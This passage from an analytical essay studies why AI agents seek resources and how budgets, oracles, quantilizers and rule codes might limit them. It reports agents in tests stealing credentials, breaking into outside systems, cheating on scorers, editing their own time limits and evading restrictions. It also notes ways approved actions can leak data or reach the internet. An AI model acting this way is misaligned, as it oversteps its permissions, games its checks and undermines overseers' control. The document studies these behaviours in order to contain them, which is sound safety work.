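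The instrumental reading seems right for the phone number and the search for information about the scorer, because in both cases the agents' reasoning connects the steps to the task. Bad configuration explains more of the harm Claude did while it thought it was in a simulation. Under either reading, open means don't fully explain the behavior, because the models differed too much in how they used them.

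### From using resources to accumulating them

Mythos 5 looked for money for one purpose and then stopped, but OpenAI's agents built up resources that might be useful later. They posted stolen credentials on the message board for others to use and maintained a hacked computer elsewhere as a shared base. In its cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages.

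Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
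| Exploring because the chance was there | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nobody checked these classifications in detail, but the 66 agents with a broader interest come closest to the general resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful. The first agent to run its own commands there reasoned that it had a large budget left and could "help broader ecosystem".

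A stock of credentials is of limited use to an agent with one exercise to pass, but it is much more useful to a group of 1,200 agents with hundreds of exercises between them, because a general way to cheat would help nearly every agent. By taking on one another's tasks, the agents in effect swapped a narrow goal for a broader one. They may therefore have accumulated credentials partly because their goal was broader, and not only because their means were open. This makes the case weaker evidence that open means are enough to lead AI systems to seek resources.

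On 19 July, in a separate test, agents based on a different research model came across material that earlier agents had collected and left behind. The new agents used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared service.

### Risking their own runs

These incidents show little sign of agents trying to preserve themselves. Anthropic says Claude didn't copy itself out of the test or deliberately try to escape, and AISI says none of its agents tried to break out of their isolated environment. OpenAI's agents did break out of their environment, but they used the access to look for ways to pass their test.

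Some agents were willing to give up their own chances of success. The group wanted to know what would happen if an agent took down its own practice target, which would almost certainly make that agent fail. One agent got permission on condition that it accepted "permadeath", and decided to go ahead. Another, which still had a very large budget, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had disqualified itself by seeing the flag too early, and that carrying on would therefore do little for its task.

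This fits the view that such agents value survival as a means, and stop valuing it when they have nothing left to gain. It would be hard to explain if they had a strong drive to survive for its own sake. One agent, however, hesitated before apparently agreeing, writing that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget.

The agents took more care to preserve their work. They backed up their notes on the message board in case their machines reset. The agent that had started the board passed its findings to a newcomer with the same task and more time. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents reported the loss on the board or waited for the service to come back. But no agent in these tests faced a person who was about to switch it off, so the tests provide less evidence about resistance to shutdown than the quiz does.

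### The runs that nobody counts

Claude broke into real systems in about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, and agents acted without authorisation in about one in 12 of AISI's runs. These rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it had a reason to, while AISI's covers two hard challenges with open internet access. The most relevant rate here is how often an agent that is stuck on its task and notices a forbidden way forward takes it, and neither figure measures that.

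OpenAI's case has a similar gap. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Wijk and colleagues mostly studied transcripts OpenAI had selected because the agents in them had used the board. Their work can show how those agents reasoned, but not whether the others never found the board, found it but didn't use it, or solved their tasks without needing it.

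They also had too much material to read themselves, so they left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

An agent that notices a way out of its test environment but doesn't use it triggers no alarm, so nobody has a reason to read its transcript. None of the three organisations has reported how many of its agents did this.

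## AI services with fixed time and computing budgets

Some of OpenAI's agents worked for days on tasks that had no solution, which gave them time to break into another company. An agent limited to ten minutes would have had much less reason to try. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed making AI safer by using systems that each do a bounded task with bounded time and resources, and then stop.

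### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services. Most early writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, had imagined a single agent that improves itself and pursues one goal. In Drexler's account, some services would translate, design machines or prove theorems, and others would develop new services. If nobody had a system for planning bus routes, one service could work out what such a system needs to do, another could build it from existing components, and another could test it. Together, the services could eventually do any task, although none would have a goal beyond its own job.

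Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates this with a superintelligent Google Translate, which could handle complicated multilingual puns but would still be just a translation app. Drexler points out that translating well would require a great deal of knowledge about history, sport and chemistry. The system's task would still be to take in one piece of text and return another.

Drexler heard the opposing argument directly from Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, as Drexler (2018) mentions in a talk with the same title as the report. In a conversation around 1990, Minsky remarked that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible chess could lead a system to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

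Drexler accepts that reasoning but thinks it covers fewer systems than people assume. He notes that Bostrom's discussion of instrumental convergence concerns agents whose final goals are about the future, while a translation system's only goal is to translate the current sentence. He writes that longer-term subgoals "would offer no net benefit" for tasks of bounded scope and duration, and would waste resources.

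A deadline alone doesn't guarantee this. The enchanted broomstick had a deadline and still flooded the workshop, because it wasn't penalised for using extra water. Drexler therefore also wants developers to penalise systems for the resources they use and for any side effects on people. This raises c in the rule that a detour is worthwhile only when p′ − p > c, so a system that optimises harder will use fewer resources.

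Drexler also expected this pressure to remove abilities that a service doesn't need. For example, he thought an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. But a single language model can translate, plan routes and write code. In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected more specialised systems, but argued that developers still adapt general models to particular roles through training and prompts. They do, but a general model in a narrow role can still represent far more options than the role requires.

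Penalizing resource use can also fail if nobody measures that use. Drexler expected that a service would not perform hidden tasks that used a lot of resources and were irrelevant to what its users wanted. ROME, the coding agent, did this when it diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency during training, possibly because the training never penalized it for using them.

Drexler still expects a pull toward resources and survival, in the form of what he calls *tropisms*, after the way plants grow toward light. Services that people find useful stay in operation and attract more computing power, much as successful companies grow, without any service planning for this. AI systems could still end up using an enormous share of resources, but because of a market rather than an agent's plan.

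### AI without a survival drive

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) gives a further reason to doubt that AI systems seek survival by default. Evolution favoured organisms that survived long enough to reproduce, whereas training favours model parameters that do well at tasks, whether or not any particular system keeps running. He compares this to breeding domestic animals, which people select for usefulness rather than for survival in the wild. He calls the result *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task.

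Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text written by people who value their lives and seek power, and can imitate those people. Reinforcement learning and commercial pressure could also produce agents that protect themselves. He calls this *contingent agency* because it depends on how people train and use a system, which they can change.

This is a good argument against assuming that every intelligent system has a deep drive to survive. But the models that interfered with a shutdown in the middle of a quiz didn't need such a drive, because the shutdown would have kept them from finishing their task. Drexler's later overview, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, says that the usual arguments are often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, and that finishing a job on time and on budget isn't an open-ended objective. That's true, but a system might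 still finish the job sooner by taking something it wasn't given.

### How long a detour can take

Suppose a task takes time L with the resources an agent already has. Getting more resources takes a setup time s, during which the agent makes no progress on the task, and then lets it work k times as fast. The agent finishes sooner only if

s + L/k < L, which means s < L(1 − 1/k)

The table shows the longest setup that breaks even.

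| Length of task | If the new resources double the speed | If they make work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 21.6 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 27 days |

However powerful the new resources are, getting them has to take less time than the original task. This makes a translation system that needs 30 seconds per document fairly safe, because there is little it could acquire in 15 seconds. An agent with a month-long project could spend two weeks getting a second computer and still come out ahead. (The theorem-prover that had to finish as soon as possible followed the same rule.)

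Many agents try to do as much as possible before a time limit, T, rather than finish early. The same rule applies with T in place of L. An agent that spends s on setup can do k(T − s) units of work instead of T, which is an improvement exactly when s < T(1 − 1/k). But the extra work might add very little if the agent would have succeeded anyway.

The effect of making agents faster depends on whether they also get bigger jobs. Suppose renting a server takes an agent 40 minutes, which is too long to be worthwhile for an hour-long task. If a new agent does everything ten times as fast, renting the server takes four minutes and the task takes six. Setup would be worthwhile only if it took three minutes or less, so the agent still shouldn't rent the server. But people are likely to give a faster agent bigger jobs, and if the new job takes it an hour, four minutes of setup is well worth it.

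Some tasks also take an hour because the hardware is slow. A faster agent can rent the server in four minutes, while the task still takes an hour on the existing hardware. The protection therefore weakens most for tasks limited by computing power, where another computer would help most.

Two other changes further weaken the limit on how much setup time is worthwhile. If the agent can keep working while the setup runs in the background, any setup that ends before the task does will save time. And if the new resources remain available for later tasks, their benefits add up. A service that translates 120 documents at 30 seconds each works for an hour, so doubling its speed is worth up to 30 minutes of setup, compared with 15 seconds for a single document. The limit stays at 15 seconds only if the agent disregards later runs or can't leave anything for them. Drexler notes in his report that developers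 can separate a system's performance of a task from its long-term memory, and keeping this limit low is a strong reason to do so.

### Enforced and requested budgets

All this assumes that the system can't give itself more time. A budget is *enforced* if something outside the system's control stops it when the budget runs out, and *requested* if the system is only instructed to stay within it. An enforced budget limits the system's means, while a requested one works more like part of its goal, because it has an effect only if the system gives it weight.

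*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit some of the software it runs on. The agent's designers decided that containment must not depend on the model's cooperation. A separate program tracks the cost of each run, and once the cost reaches a cap, it ends the run at the next call to the model. By default, the agent has no network access, and it never receives the credentials that the surrounding system uses.

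The lack of a network matters because a networked agent could use computers that the meter doesn't cover. A cap on total computing would remove the agent's reason to get more computing for a better answer only if the cap also covered those computers.

Most designs combine both kinds of limit. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a model learns its budget at the start and gets an update each time it has used another tenth. When it has used nine tenths, it receives an instruction to finish. In the text-based tests, if the model ignores this instruction, the system submits its latest answer when the budget runs out, even if an earlier one was better. The model therefore has a practical reason to cooperate, but the system doesn't rely on its cooperation to enforce the budget.

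### The AI Scientist's two-hour limit

The best-known case of an AI system editing its own budget dates from 2024. The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built with university researchers, uses language models to think of research ideas, run experiments and write papers. Its designers gave each experiment two hours. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one experiment ran out of time, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster.

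By the rule for setup time, this detour was well worth taking, since changing one number takes seconds and would have gained two hours. More resources seem to help the system with its work. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a strong correlation between the computing power available for a paper and the paper's quality.

The original paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), says that the system had minimal sandboxing, so little separated its code from the computer it ran on. It describes two other unexpected behaviors. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until someone stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of its progress at every step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Sakana AI's announcement, also titled *The AI Scientist*, presents the relaunching as the system's attempt to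 increase its chance of success.

Sceptics thought people read too much into this. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* says it is technically true that the system edited its own code to remove its limitations, but that this is less exciting than it sounds. A reader who checked the released code found no instruction that mentioned the time limit or told the system to leave it alone. The limit also seems to have been in the experiment file, which the system was supposed to edit. The same reader thought the relaunching came from confusing instructions and that the terabyte of saved files was just wasted space.

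The sceptics seem right about the terabyte and probably about the relaunching. Using a lot of storage isn't the same as seeking it, and the files had no use that would make saving them a subgoal. The time limit is a better example of instrumental reasoning, because the system wrote in its notes that the run had timed out and proposed a longer limit. But it's poor evidence that the system would defy a limit, because its designers hadn't enforced this one and don't seem to have requested it clearly either.

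*CodeScientist* (2025) describes a similar system with the same 7,200-second limit, but the container running the experiment enforces it. The instructions warn that the container will stop any experiment that runs too long, and suggest using less data. Rewriting the experiment code can't change the container's time limit, so the sensible response is to run a smaller experiment.

### Do newer agents keep to a limit?

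Later evidence on requested limits is mixed. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, Claude models consistently use about the same share of whatever time they think they have. The researchers changed only the time limit they stated to Claude Opus 5.5. The model stopped sooner when told it had four hours than when told it had longer, often after about an hour when designing an aircraft. No run reached its limit, so the difference came from the stated limit alone.

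Stopping early lowered Opus's scores. The researchers compared one longer run with the best of several shorter runs. The longer run scored 13 points higher on training a model and 7 to 8 points higher on designing buildings and aircraft, but they tied on page layout and on filling gaps in data. An agent that always chose the plan with the highest expected score would have used more of its time. Opus left most of its time unused, so it did not behave like a system that seeks as many resources as it can get.

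Models other than Claude also stop before using their full budgets, including on tasks outside engineering. *ReplicationBench* (2025) gave agents up to six hours and five million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to reproduce results from astrophysics papers. Most stopped before reaching either limit because they thought they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve.

Agents are less reliable when a limit gets in the way of the task. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) tested agents on planning itineraries within a budget. The agents released plans that exceeded the budget in 15% to 30% of cases, and plans that broke some other rule they had seen in a further 8% to 13%. A system that checked plans before releasing them never released a plan with either kind of violation. Many of the agents' violations may be planning errors rather than deliberate choices,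 but in both cases, asking an agent to stay within a budget does not ensure that it will.

Some violations are clearly more than miscalculations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. These figures don't concern time limits, but they suggest that a capable agent with a hard task may treat an instruction as one consideration among several. A budget meant to protect people from such an agent therefore has to be enforced.

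### Would bounded services stay bounded?

Even if budgets work, competition may push people to loosen them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools, which only give people information or advice, will tend to lose out to agents, which act on their own. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. Choosing its own actions can also make it better at thinking, because it can decide which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem. Companies therefore have an incentive to turn their tools into agents.

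This prediction has held up well, since many leading language models now work as agents. Drexler could reply that an agent can be a service too, and his report includes agents among the products that AI development will provide. But Branwen's argument works even if every goal stays small, because competition pushes systems toward narrow goals and open means. A coding agent is more competitive if it has a web browser, a command line and more time, whether or not its goal ever extends beyond one piece of software.

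Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper on broadly scoped goals, raised a wider set of objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Ngo also doubted that all work can be divided between services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that task. He also expected services that need similar abilities to merge, because one system that learns new tasks quickly is more efficient than many separate ones.

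Language models support Ngo's view on merging, at least for the underlying model. They support Drexler's view in another respect, because abilities can be merged without merging goals. The same model can serve millions of separate conversations and tasks, each with its own instructions and limits.

Discussion of Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report raised a related worry, that someone might find a single learning algorithm that works for everything and build a general agent before the services exist. One commenter replied that a general algorithm needn't make a system more goal-directed, since developers could put it inside each service. This is a fair reply about goals, but a general algorithm would still let each service represent more options.

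By 2023, Drexler had moved closer to his critics' view. He thought language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though AI services reduced their value. He still saw no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more useful or safer than an organisation of task-focused ones.

### Hours or weeks of work

In late 2026, commercial models can work for so long that a time limit alone offers little protection against resource seeking. Under a four-hour limit like the one in *OWE-Bench*, an agent that can double its speed will get more done if the setup takes less than two hours, and anyone with an account can rent a cloud computer in minutes. OpenAI's agents worked for days in its cybersecurity tests, and Snider wrote of leaving Claude unsupervised on a computer for weeks.

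The people who set up these services mostly determine how freely they run. The *Infinity Machine* agents have no network access by default. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap software, gives them internet access, a powerful graphics processor and permission to call another language model. The instructions describe the agent's action space as unconstrained as long as it delivers its work in the required form, but they forbid it to circumvent blocks on prohibited resources.

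That test still has a strong limit, because the surrounding software stops the agent when its time or its budget for model calls runs out. The same budget covers the agent's own reasoning and its calls to the other model, so asking for help leaves less for reasoning. This is close to what Drexler meant by charging systems for resources.

Longer runs also give agents more chances to find a weak point. The software developer Schmalbach discusses an OpenAI model built to run for much longer than earlier ones. When restrictions stopped the earlier models from submitting a change to a software project, they gave up, but the newer model kept trying until it found a way through. OpenAI paused access to the model and, according to *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions*, added monitoring that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the agent automatically.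 This is a single incident reported by OpenAI itself, so it doesn't show how often longer runs lead to such behaviour.

### When many short tasks form one long one

A company can chain many services together for a large project, and the chain may run for months even if no single service runs for more than a minute. Ngo's most serious objection concerns the overseer, the system that assigns work to the other services. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and its task could last as long as the project. It would also have open means, because it could use whatever the other services can do. By the rule for setup time, an overseer with a 30-day project has about a million times as much room for detours as a service with a three-second task.

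Ngo guessed that Drexler would also divide the overseer into bounded services, and Drexler's later writing does roughly that. In this design, several systems propose competing plans, people choose among them with AI advice, other systems carry out tasks with fixed authority and resources, and monitors report problems. It is still unclear whether this can compete with a single overseer. Ngo expected companies to stop involving people once human decisions were no better than the AI's, and then to give the whole system a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

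Budgets have to cover the whole chain of runs as well as each run. If each run can spend at most $10 but an overseer can start 1,000 runs, the project can spend $10,000 without any run breaking its limit. *Infinity Machine* therefore adds a budget for the whole session, which stops new agents from starting. An overseer could also ask its owners for a larger budget, as government agencies do, and no technical limit would prevent the owners from agreeing.

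The services might also cooperate in ways that nobody intended. Drexler argues that designers can easily prevent this by using many different systems with different information, opposing roles and no memory of earlier tasks. He writes that cooperation is easier when the systems are few and similar, can see what the others do over many rounds, and can carry out a plan without all of them taking part.

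OpenAI's agents on the message board met all these conditions except the small number. Nearly all of them ran on one model, they faced the same kind of test, and they could read one another's messages for days. A way to cheat was useful to the agents that joined in, even if others didn't. The attack on Hugging Face therefore doesn't refute Drexler's claim about diverse systems with separate roles. But running many copies of one model is cheaper and simpler than building varied rivals, so developers who want the protection he describes will have to spend more.

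## Systems restricted to answers or approved actions

Time and spending limits can cut short a long detour, but they don't stop an agent from doing something harmful in its first few minutes. Developers can also remove some of a system's options, make it search them less thoroughly, or change its goal so that some ways of succeeding count as failing.

| Restriction | Does it close the action space? | Main cost |
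|---|---|---|
| Only answer questions | It limits outputs, but not what readers do with them | People have to carry out the work |
| Use only approved tools and actions | Yes, if the effects of every combination are limited too | The system can't do useful things that nobody listed |
| Pick at random from the best of a trusted person's likely plans | Mostly no, but the system searches less hard | The system misses the very best plans |
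| Do what an overseer would approve of | No, it changes the goal | The overseer may not understand a good plan |
| Follow trained rules about means | No, it changes the goal | Some tasks stay undone |

### Text as an action space

AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an *oracle*. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI system but could still be dangerous. LessWrong's entry *Oracle AI* lists some of the problems they discuss, including how to confine an oracle physically, whether it could manipulate people, and which questions are safe to ask.

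An oracle can answer questions but has no bank account, network connection or other means of acting on its answers. If someone asks it how to prove a theorem, it can recommend breaking into a data centre for more computing power, but a person would have to do it. The drawback is that people also have to carry out its harmless recommendations. A programmer using an oracle has to make each change it suggests, run the program and report what went wrong, while a coding agent does all this itself.

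Text still gives an oracle a lot of choice. Suppose it knows only 1,000 words. The number of possible ten-word answers is then

1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰

Most possible ten-word answers are nonsense, but if ten words would make sense at each position, ten billion answers would be sensible. Once an answer reaches 181 words, there are more possible strings than Thompson's evolved circuit had settings. Limiting a system to text therefore closes its action space only as Thompson's search was closed, by fixing the form of the outputs but not their effects.

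The number of outputs is also a poor measure of their effects, which depend on who or what receives them. A single yes or no matters a great deal if a general has asked whether to launch a missile, while a million different essays all have the same effect if nobody reads them. The proof checker Lean only accepts or rejects an answer, but a customer who reads a sales chatbot's messages might do almost anything. If a program runs every answer as a computer command, the oracle has become a language-model agent, even though it still produces only text.

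### An answer with only one correct value

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much narrower kind of oracle, called *Scientist AI*. One part of it generates theories about what causes what. Another takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. If it rounds to the nearest percentage point, it has only 101 possible outputs, and only one is right for any query. Ideally, this leaves the system no room to choose an output for the effects it would have.

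But some questions have more than one right answer, because the forecast changes the event. Bengio and colleagues mention election forecasts. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning if the system forecasts 60%. If it forecasts 95%, the other side's donors give up and the chance really does rise to 95%. Both forecasts are accurate. If the system's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), an accurate forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p):

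0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

A system that minimizes its penalty would forecast 95% and so help decide the election. Even though its only goal is accuracy and its only action is reporting a number, it can still lower its penalty by influencing people.

Bengio and colleagues would remove this incentive by asking the system about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or its forecast has no effect. The only right answer is then 60%, but that answer may be wrong about the real world, where people react to forecasts.

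Scientist AI's designers argue that an AI system needs three things to be dangerous in the ways they describe: intelligence, *affordances* (ways to act in the world) and goal-directedness. They think that removing one would prevent most ways of losing control, but their design greatly reduces affordances and also aims to eliminate goals. This redundancy is sensible engineering, but if Scientist AI turned out to be safe, we couldn't tell whether its limited means or its lack of a goal had made it so.

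The Alignment Forum version of *Oracle AI* gives an argument that an oracle needs a goal. Few of the many possible beliefs are correct, so a system that finds the correct ones must be searching for them, and that search has a goal. Bengio and colleagues use "goal" more narrowly, to mean a preference about what happens in the world. By their definition, a system that learns to match the frequencies in its data has no goal, but a system that artificially gives extra weight to a certain answer does.

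This distinction seems right, but it doesn't settle whether Scientist AI would seek more computing power. More computing power would make it more accurate, as Bengio and colleagues stress, so computing power is useful to it, as it is to a theorem-prover. It has a reason to seek more only if it aims to be accurate in future and represents some way to get computers. The design is meant to rule out the first condition. However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate the ideal system, and their paper presents a research plan rather than test results.

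A user could also turn the system into an agent. A simple program could ask Scientist AI how likely each of 1,000 actions is to make money, carry out the best one, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk and propose that a second copy of the system estimate how likely each question or answer is to cause harm, and withhold the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. They say such a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so it could be expensive.

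The threshold would also have to take account of repeated use. If each action has a 0.5% chance of causing harm and the threshold is 1%, every action passes. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 such actions causes harm is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

### Approved tools and actions

With an approved-action list, a program outside the model blocks any action the model requests that isn't on the list. This works whatever the goal is and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The rules of chess similarly limit a chess engine to legal moves.

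Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a looser version of the approved list. Users can list commands it may run without asking and commands it may not run at all, and can have it ask for permission in other cases. With a strict list, the agent would have to give up whenever it needed something its users hadn't thought of. Asking for permission partly avoids this problem, but it takes up the users' time, and someone who has to approve 200 requests in a day may stop reading them.

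A short list of approved commands can still leave the action space open, because an agent can combine them. With 20 commands, it can form about 10¹³ different sequences of ten. A list of complete routines, like the coffee robot's, avoids this problem but is much less useful.

A single approved command can be just as open. An agent allowed to edit and run a project's tests can run almost any code by putting it in a test. A command that looks up a web address sends the address to an outside server, so an agent could leak a password by including it in the address. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an approved service for installing software. A list of approved actions closes the action space only if something else, such as a computer with no route to the internet, limits what those actions can do.

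Restricting a system's options doesn't have to make it much less useful when designers know what an honest solution needs. Thaman's agents solved almost as many tasks in the restricted environment as in the open one. Restrictions probably reduce usefulness more in open-ended work such as research, where nobody knows in advance which tools will help.

### Quantilizers

A system can also keep its options but search less hard for the best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to systems that always pick the plan with the highest expected score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

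A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a competent person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and keeps the best ones, which together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth, and with q = 1 it imitates the person.

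Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Discarding everything outside the best fraction q leaves probabilities that add up to q, so the quantilizer divides them by q to make them add up to 1. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

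Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm from the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted distribution. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, as long as they have good reason to think that the trusted source rarely takes them.

Suppose a mathematician trying to prove a theorem would break into a data centre one time in a million, and that the scores of the mathematician's possible plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

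| q | Average score of the chosen plan | Highest possible chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 improves the average plan by about 5% but allows 100 times as much harm, which looks like a bad trade. The trade would look better if good plans were very rare, since a larger q would then mostly pick mediocre ones. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes the choice of q as a trade between capability and safety that people can adjust to their tolerance of risk.

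As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that a quantilizer with q = 1/t gets the highest expected score of any system that makes no action more than t times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution.

A quantilizer leaves the action space mostly open. It takes only actions that the trusted source might take, but these include rare ones. It may also gather resources in ordinary ways. If 5% of mathematicians would ask for a second computer, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might do so up to half the time. That is probably fine, since sensible people make such requests.

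The bound is much weaker for a series of choices. If a system quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular ten-step plan can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be under the trusted distribution of actions. This matters when a plan is harmful but each of its steps looks harmless. To keep the original bound, the system would have to choose a complete plan at once, and its designers would need a trusted distribution of complete plans.

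A trustworthy distribution is also hard to find. Developers already do something similar to quantilizing when they have a language model write n answers and keep the one with the best score, which makes no answer more than n times as likely as the model alone would make it. But GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity test runs. Quantilizing that behaviour with q = 0.1 would put the bound on cheating above 100%, which gives no protection. For a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's tests, the bound would be 8%.

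### Doing what an overseer would approve of

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested changing what the system is trying to do. His essay *Approval directed agents* begins with the worry that machines with their own objectives could shape the future as much as people do. An approval-directed agent predicts how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating rather than the one that best achieves some outcome.

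For the theorem-prover, stealing a second computer raises the chance of a proof but gets a terrible rating, so the agent doesn't do it. Asking the owners for another computer might get a good rating. The agent can still choose from the same actions as before, but the actions themselves are now rated. A larger gain doesn't automatically outweigh the objection to stealing, the way it did for the machine built to compute digits of pi, because the gain counts only as much as the overseer thinks it should.

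Christiano expected this approach to keep most of the benefits of pursuing goals while being easier to define and less sensitive to mistakes. The overseer has to judge only the proposed action, not the whole future that might follow from it. But if the overseer can't see why a brilliant plan would work, the agent may pass it over. The discussion of *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* calls this kind of loss an "alignment tax", meaning the usefulness lost by making a system safer.

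The agent's incentives also depend on when the overseer rates its actions. An agent that seeks the highest rating after it has acted has a reason to deceive or flatter the overseer. But if the agent instead predicts how the overseer would rate an action before it is taken, knowing fully what the action involves, it has nothing to gain from changing the overseer's mind later.

A thorough search can still find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives a top rating to one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that considers ten harmful actions has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a mistake, while one that considers a million will find about 100. Both agents have the same goal and predictor, so a wider range of options makes an agent more dangerous even when its only aim is to do what people approve of.

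### Microsoft's draft code

Developers can also train a model to follow rules about how it pursues its goals. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must treat any violation of the code as a failure, a rule meant to address the worry that AI systems will go to dangerous lengths to complete a task.

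Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, gives a fuller account. The code ranks above the instructions of the companies that deploy the models, which in turn rank above the preferences of users. If a model can succeed only by meaningfully violating the code, it has to fail. Several of the rules deal directly with survival and resources:

- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
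- It should have only the system access that it needs.
- Autonomous work must have an agreed stopping point, and the model may not continue past it or restart without new permission.
- Web pages, files and other AI systems have no authority over the model by default.

The last rule would apply to the OpenAI agent that justified carrying on partly because its peers were doing the same.

Counting a violation as a failure is weaker than it sounds if the model merely treats it as losing the task. Suppose an honest attempt has a 1% chance of success and a shortcut has a 90% chance, but the model thinks the shortcut breaks the rules with probability v. If breaking them is no worse than failing, the shortcut looks better when

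(1 − v) × 0.90 > 0.01

which is true for any v below about 98.9%. On an impossible task, even a tiny chance that the shortcut is allowed would be enough. OpenAI's agents were in roughly this position, and Claude talked itself into believing that a real target was part of a simulation. The rule works better if obeying it comes first and completing the task second, which is how Hennis describes the code. A model that is unsure should then stop or ask. The cost is more unfinished work, and Hennis advises companies to warn their service desks that a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed.

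Nobody has tested models trained on this code, because Microsoft isn't using it in training yet. Microsoft plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide models from 2027. Explicit rules clearly helped Gemini in the shutdown quiz, and probably helped OpenAI's models in the rerun of ExploitGym. Those rules were given in the instructions, though, and rules learned in training may be more or less reliable.

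*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, already plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic warns in it that Claude might not always live up to this description. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, which is hard to reconcile with any sensible rule about acceptable means.

Outsiders can check some requirements in such a document more easily than others. *SpecEval* (2025), a method for testing whether models follow their developers' published guidelines, notes that OpenAI's guidelines range from explicit safety constraints to traits such as "rational optimism". Testing whether a model continued past its stopping point is much easier than testing whether it was optimistic for good reasons. Hennis recommends treating Microsoft's code as evidence of the company's intentions, not as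 a control on the models' behavior.

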